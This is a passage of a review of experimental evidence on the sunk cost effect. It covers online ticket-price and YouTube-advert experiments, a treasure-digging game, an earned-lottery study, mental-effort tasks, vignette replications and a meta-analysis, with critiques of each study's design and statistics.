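Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, describe two similar studies in education. Ketel and colleagues (2016) used randomly drawn envelopes to set the discount on extra tutorials, so that nobody could take the discount as a sign of quality. They found no overall effect on attendance in a sample of 327. But in poor areas of Ecuador, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) found higher attendance in schools whose pupils had to pay for their uniforms. That study compares paying with getting something free, which may not be the same as comparing a high price with a low one.

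None of the null results excludes a small effect. A study that divides 327 people into two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.31 SD. It would very probably detect an effect as large as the 0.6 SD found in the theatre study, but would usually miss one of 0.1 SD.

### A ticket that costs more than expected

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest another reason why discounts might fail to produce the effect. Suppose people compare what they get with a reference point, such as what they would expect at the normal price, and care twice as much about each dollar below that point as about each dollar above it. A discount puts a satisfied customer further above the reference point, so they have no reason to change what they do. A surcharge may push the customer below it, where each extra dollar of benefit counts double, so they keep using what they bought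 for longer to make up the loss.

In their model, a person chooses a time t to maximise v(f(t) − p) − c(t), where f(t) is the benefit from using the thing for that long, p is the price and c(t) is the cost of the time and effort. The function v has a slope of 1 above the reference point and a steeper slope, λ, below it. Someone above the reference point stops when f′(t) = c′(t), and someone below it stops when λf′(t) = c′(t). The price appears in neither condition, so it affects how long a person uses the thing only when it moves them from one side of the reference point to the other, or when they stop exactly at the reference point, having used the thing just long enough to reach it.

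Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 1,806 people in the United States. Participants earned $2.75 in a short memory game, then bought a ticket to a second game in which they counted the zeros in strings of digits. The pay per round fell over time, and they could stop whenever they liked. They knew before buying that the ticket would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 with equal probability, but learned the actual price only afterwards. This design removes both selection and price signals, because everyone accepted the same gamble with the same information.

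The researchers also told participants that the average total bonus was $4, hoping they would treat it as a reference point. Someone with a $2.50 ticket needed to earn $3.75 from counting to reach that total, which took about 19 minutes in a pilot study. With the cheaper tickets, reaching it took less than average effort. The model therefore predicted that the $0.50 and $1.50 groups would play for the same length of time, and the $2.50 group for longer. The brackets in the table show approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

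| Ticket price | Counting pay needed for a $4 bonus | Predicted play time | Extra minutes over the $0.50 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1.75 | baseline | n/a |
| $1.50 | $2.75 | same as baseline | 0.6 (−0.7 to 1.9) |
| $2.50 | $3.75 | longer | 1.1 (−0.2 to 2.3) |

People with the most expensive ticket played 1.1 minutes longer than people with the cheapest, and the average playing time was 13.7 minutes. The effect was 0.09 SD, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.054 (the two-tailed value would be about 0.11). A one-tailed test is defensible because Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2022) predicted the direction in their registered plan, *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*. The one-tailed value falls to 0.044 with controls for demographics, and to 0.027 without the 57 people who gave a wrong answer when asked about their ticket price or the average bonus. The evidence for an effect is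 therefore modest, and the effect is small even though the $2 difference in price was more than most participants could expect to earn elsewhere in the time they played.

Total earnings were $1.97 lower in the $2.50 group than in the $0.50 group, so the extra play recovered on average only about 3 cents of the $2 difference, with a margin of error of about 15 cents. This rules out the idea that people were all working towards a fixed income.

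The predicted difference between gains and losses did not appear. Play time rose by about 0.6 minutes from the cheapest ticket to the middle one, and by another 0.5 from the middle one to the most expensive. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.93). The total effect was so small that the experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference, but the result does not support the theory that earlier studies failed because they used discounts.

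A simpler possibility is that the effect is usually small. Even if sunk costs explain the whole Singapore estimate, a typical difference in sunk cost (one SD, or about S$4,000) adds only 17 km of driving a month, or 0.03 SD.

### Adverts before videos

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also tested the effect with time instead of money. YouTube normally lets viewers skip certain adverts after five seconds. For four weeks in 2022, a browser extension randomly set this delay to zero, five or ten seconds for 410 people. They had installed the extension for another study and probably did not connect it with the change. The final sample covered 11,328 videos. Viewers spent 6.8 seconds (35 per cent) longer on adverts when the delay was ten seconds than when it was zero.

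They did not watch more of the videos afterwards. Average viewing time was 1.9 seconds lower in the ten-second condition, with a 95 per cent interval from 21 seconds lower to 17 seconds higher. For videos shorter than ten minutes, which give a more precise estimate, it was 6.5 seconds lower, with an interval from 15 seconds lower to 2 seconds higher. The researchers also found no significant difference between shortening the wait and lengthening it.

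The ten-second wait also raised the share of people who left before the video started by 5.2 percentage points, or 28 per cent, compared with the zero-second condition. Someone who closes the page on seeing a ten-second countdown is not responding to a sunk cost, because most of the wait is still to come. These departures make the test hard to interpret, because an average that includes the people who left mixes any sunk cost effect with the deterrent effect of waiting. Leaving them out brings back the selection problem, since keener viewers are more likely to stay.

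Across the whole sample, people who started a video watched for about 292 seconds on average. If the extra people who left would have watched for that long, their leaving would have lowered the overall average by about 15 seconds, which is well within the study's margin of error. They were probably less interested than most, so the true drop may be smaller. A sunk cost effect of several seconds among the viewers who stayed could therefore be hidden in the overall average, but the results are equally compatible with no effect.

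## Experiments with real money, repeated scenarios and the pooled results

In a paid experiment, the researcher sets the rules, so they can often work out the best choice. The online ticket game, one such experiment, found only a small sunk cost effect. Results from others range from a clear effect to its reverse.

### The treasure islands

Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, had people play a computer game about digging for treasure on a series of islands. According to the players' rules, *Short Instructions for Treasure Hunt Game*, each island has 20 sites and each treasure is worth 5 points. A player has 200 clicks, enough to dig up ten islands completely, but on most voyages may leave an island at any time. Sailing to the next island costs points. The fare is high or low depending on the wind, and has no effect on how much treasure the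 island holds. At the end, players receive cash for one randomly chosen voyage.

Once a player has landed, the fare is a sunk cost. Friedman and colleagues expected people to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach.

They published the calculation of the best strategy as *Matlab code*. It works backwards from the last click. Suppose a player has l clicks left and has found h treasures in n digs on the current island. Let p be the chance of treasure at the next site, and V the value of playing as well as possible from then on. The player compares:

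Value of digging = 5p + p × V(l − 1, h + 1, n + 1) + (1 − p) × V(l − 1, h, n + 1)

Value of leaving = −7 + the value of the first dig on a new island and all that follows

The 7 is the average fare to the next island. The fare already paid appears in neither line.

For example, suppose that each island is equally likely to hold any number of treasures from 2 to 18, and that players cannot see how many. On a new island, the chance of treasure at the first site is 50 per cent. After four empty sites, the chance at the fifth is only about 27 per cent. A dig is then worth about 1.35 points on this island and 2.5 on a new one, so a player who moves recovers a 7-point fare after about six digs. Roughly speaking, a player with ten digs left should sail to a new island and a player with four left should stay, whatever the trip to this island cost.

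Friedman and colleagues tried eleven variations, including different visual displays, different fares, and showing the island's value on arrival instead of letting players discover it. They found a "surprisingly small" sunk cost effect that barely changed when they tried to manipulate its psychological causes. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2004) called the effect "small and erratic" in an earlier draft with the same title. *Sunk-Cost Fallacy with Partial Reversibility* (Haita, 2014) reports that the number of clicks did not differ significantly between cheap and expensive islands.

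The game leaves out much of what might make people persist in ordinary life. Players don't have to explain a wasted fare to a boss, and a high fare is not a sign of a better island. The sunk costs were also small, with fares of around 7 points against an average of 50 points' worth of treasure per island, so even a strong tendency to "get one's money's worth" might not show up clearly.

Players also visited many islands and could learn from their mistakes. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* lists the game among studies in which the effect shrank or vanished when people could learn. Augenblick similarly found a smaller effect among experienced bidders in penny auctions. However, the game's small average effect does not by itself show that learning reduced it.

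Ronayne and colleagues object that the players did not create the sunk cost by their own actions, and they consider such responsibility important for the effect. This objection seems only partly right. On most voyages, players chose which way to sail, and they decided when to leave. They did not choose whether the fare was high or low, but the comparison would not have been fair if they had.

### A lottery earned by work

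Ronayne and colleagues made people work for a lottery ticket and then offered them a better one. In 2019 they recruited 528 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Most had to count letters in five blocks of Latin text, with a minute for each block. The later blocks were harder for people who had done well on the first, so that everyone would put in a similar effort. Those who scored at least 6 out of 10 earned the ticket, which had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10.

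The researchers then unexpectedly offered to exchange this ticket for one with a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. Keeping the old ticket cost $1 on average and had no advantage. Of the 268 people who had earned the old ticket, 62 (23 per cent) kept it.

Another group got the worse ticket for free before receiving the same offer, and 14 of 197 (7 per cent) kept the worse ticket. Ronayne and colleagues used this group to measure the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more simply because they have it. The sunk cost effect differs in that the person must have spent something to get the thing. Ronayne and colleagues regard the endowment effect as an essential part of the sunk cost effect, and conclude that it accounts for about a third of the 23 per cent.

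However, their own formal definition of the sunk cost effect is the difference between the two groups, which is 16 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly 10 to 22). This is still a substantial effect, and it comes from a randomised comparison.

The main doubt is whether everyone understood the offer. A third group chose between the two tickets without owning either, and none of its 25 members took the worse one. Ronayne and colleagues take this as evidence that confusion is an unlikely explanation. But even if each person had a one in ten chance of choosing the worse ticket by mistake, nobody in a group of 25 would do so about 7 per cent of the time.

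People who scored one standard deviation higher on a verbal reasoning test were 17 to 18 percentage points less likely to keep the worse ticket. Ronayne and colleagues suggest that knowledge and experience help people recognise the bias. The same pattern would also appear if some people had lost track of the instructions, and those who did the counting task had more instructions to follow. On the other hand, 38 of the 306 people who started the task failed to earn a ticket and so left the comparison. If they were the least attentive, the 23 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

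### When a larger outlay makes people stop

Haita gave some people 40 units of an imaginary asset and sold 40 units to others at a low or a high price. She set their starting cash so that everyone who had the units had the same amount of money left. They then had to end up with 50 units of that asset, a cheaper alternative, or a mix of both. The best choice was to sell all 40 units and buy only the alternative.

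Across the whole sample, people who had paid for the first asset were no more likely to keep it than those who got it free. But the task was too hard to be a good test, since only 27 per cent of the group that got the asset free made the best choice. Haita found an effect among people she judged to have understood the task, but it was no larger at the high price than at the low one. She chose these groups after seeing the results, and warns that the findings may not replicate.

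Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, studied a more direct continuation decision, in which people invested in a project and then chose whether to invest more to continue it. The larger the initial investment, the less likely they were to continue. The standard sunk cost effect did appear in hypothetical scenarios, so the reversal is hard to attribute to an unusual set of participants.

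One of their explanations is that people dislike risk and think about the project separately from the rest of their money. Suppose someone has $20 for the experiment and values money by its square root. Continuing costs another $4 and gives an even chance of receiving $12 or nothing.

- **After sinking $4**, the person has $16 left. Stopping is worth √16 = 4. Continuing leaves either $12 or $24, which is worth 4.18 on average, so the person continues.
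- **After sinking $16**, the person has $4 left. Stopping is worth √4 = 2. Continuing leaves either nothing or $12, which is worth 1.73 on average, so the person stops.

The project is equally good in both cases, but the person who has lost more is less able to bear another loss. Thaler's account predicts the opposite, because each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Negrini and colleagues argue that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could also produce the reversal. Ronayne and colleagues mention another possible explanation from Heath (1995), that people set a budget for an activity and stop when they feel they have spent enough.

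### Mental effort

Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, tested whether people would continue a project after investing mental effort instead of money. They ran the experiment with 36 people in a laboratory and repeated it with 89 online. Participants saw "projects" with a 40, 50 or 60 per cent chance of success and decided whether to take part, which meant solving a sum in their heads. Some projects ended after one sum. Others required a second, and people could solve it or abandon the project. Participants expected $1 for each success among five randomly chosen projects, but everyone received a fixed $5 bonus.

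In the laboratory, 84 per cent of participants were more willing to invest effort in a project they had already worked on than in a new one, as were 92 per cent of participants online. The table, calculated from the coefficients that Bogdanov and colleagues report, gives the chance that a typical participant would agree to the next sum when the project had a 50 per cent chance of success.

| Effort already invested | Laboratory: easier sum next | Laboratory: harder sum next | Online: easier sum next | Online: harder sum next |
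|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 63% | 75% | 48% |
| An easier sum | 96% | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| A harder sum | 94% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The difference between the top row and the other two is very large, but the choices were not equivalent. People deciding whether to start a project knew that it might require a second sum, as two-thirds of the projects did, while people deciding whether to continue had only one sum left to pay. Continuing was therefore a better deal, so people had a good reason to be more willing to continue than to start.

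Selection also inflates the difference. People reached the second decision only if they had agreed to the first sum, whereas the top row includes the projects they turned down. Bogdanov and colleagues adjusted for each person's average willingness to invest, but that average would not capture changes during the session, such as someone starting fewer projects while tired or bored.

The comparison between the bottom two rows avoids the first problem because everyone in it had one sum left. On average, the amount of earlier effort made no significant difference. But when the next sum was hard, people whose first sum had also been hard were more likely to continue, by about 4 percentage points in the laboratory and 7 online.

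Bogdanov and colleagues interpret this as a sunk cost effect. They acknowledge that doing one hard sum may have made people more confident about another, and that hard sums also took slightly longer, so time could have contributed. Selection is again a possible explanation, because people who dislike hard sums would often have refused the first one and never reached the second decision.

They also suggest that the effect may be easier to find in continuation decisions, where stopping means getting nothing for the earlier effort, than in usage decisions. Earlier studies that used money in a similar task found the effect. But Negrini and colleagues studied a continuation decision with money and found the reverse, so the type of decision cannot be the whole explanation.

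Two preregistered experiments in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* (2025) tested whether the sunk cost effect depends on a wish to avoid waste. In the first, people were more likely to persist after investing their own effort, even when stopping would waste nothing. In the second, they persisted more when a partner had invested the effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decisions, a result the researchers had not predicted. If these results hold up, the effect does not require a wish to avoid waste, though such a wish could still strengthen it in other situations.

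### Asking the scenario questions again

Before the partner experiment, Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, ran eight vignette experiments with 6,076 people in total and found that they responded to costs that someone else had borne. Chance is an unlikely explanation with samples this large, so the scenario effect seems fairly easy to reproduce, at least in some forms.

The sunk cost effect does not replicate every time. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* repeated three scenarios that Arkes had published in 1996 and found the predicted effect in two of them. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a series of direct replications in which Otto (2010) could not reproduce a result from Cunha and Caldieraro (2009). The original study had reported that people who learned of a slightly better product were more likely to stay with an imaginary purchase if choosing the original product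 had taken more mental work.

According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Baron and colleagues (1993) included one of the 1985 questions in a study of 101 children aged 5 to 12. About 30 per cent gave the sunk cost answer and another 30 per cent were unsure. In a follow-up study, the correlation between children's answers to two questions was only 0.17, similar to the weak consistency that Białek and Biesiada found.

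Haita describes a study by Tan and Yates (1995) that resembles the 1985 test of economics students. Students who had learned about sunk costs ignored them when the question looked like a textbook example, but not when they chose between two resorts near Singapore. Stating the expected future returns also reduced the effect. This suggests that some people who appear to be responding to past spending are instead making assumptions about future returns that the question leaves out.

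Repeating a vignette can show whether people give the same answers again, but it does not fix flaws in the question. In the ski trip vignette, for example, a higher price can make a trip seem better.

The field experiments with chlorine, bed nets and tutorials are the closest successors to the theatre study. Haita describes the chlorine study, published 25 years after the theatre study, as the second field experiment on the sunk cost effect.

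Some studies have compared what people say with what they do. Haita notes that households in the chlorine study showed a sunk cost effect in their answers to hypothetical questions but not in their use of the product. Ronayne and colleagues asked participants 18 scenario questions, including Thaler's snowstorm and two from Arkes and Blumer, and combined the eight most closely related to one another into a scale. Scores on this scale had a correlation of 0.26 with keeping the worse lottery ticket.

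They conclude that the scale is an appropriate substitute for observing behaviour, but that seems too strong. A correlation of 0.26 means people's scores account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in what they did. A yes-or-no choice limits how high the correlation could go, but the scale would still be a poor guide to what any one person will do.

### Pooling the studies

In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 effect sizes from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They considered only monetary sunk costs. They analysed usage and continuation decisions separately because they expected different factors to strengthen or weaken the effect in each. They argued that earlier reviews had missed this distinction and that it might help explain conflicting results.

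The separation is useful but does not solve the problems of the original studies. If respondents took a large past investment as evidence that a project was promising, pooling many such studies would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of that inference and the sunk cost, without isolating the sunk cost effect. Publication bias can also inflate a pooled average, because studies that find an effect are often easier to publish.

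Most of the 98 effect sizes probably come from hypothetical choices. Haita, writing around the same time, knew of only three laboratory studies of the sunk cost fallacy besides her own: the treasure game, an experiment on how people value lotteries, and one on how they use information they have paid for. Field experiments were just as rare. Even if her list was incomplete and some studies supplied several effect sizes, real decisions are unlikely to make up a large share of the total.

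The meta-analysis is therefore most useful for showing which features of a scenario change people's answers. It cannot establish how large the effect is when people's own money is at stake, especially as Negrini and colleagues found opposite effects in scenarios and in paid choices. It also predates most of the stronger evidence on real behaviour, including the studies of penny auctions, Singapore cars and company takeovers, and the earned lottery.
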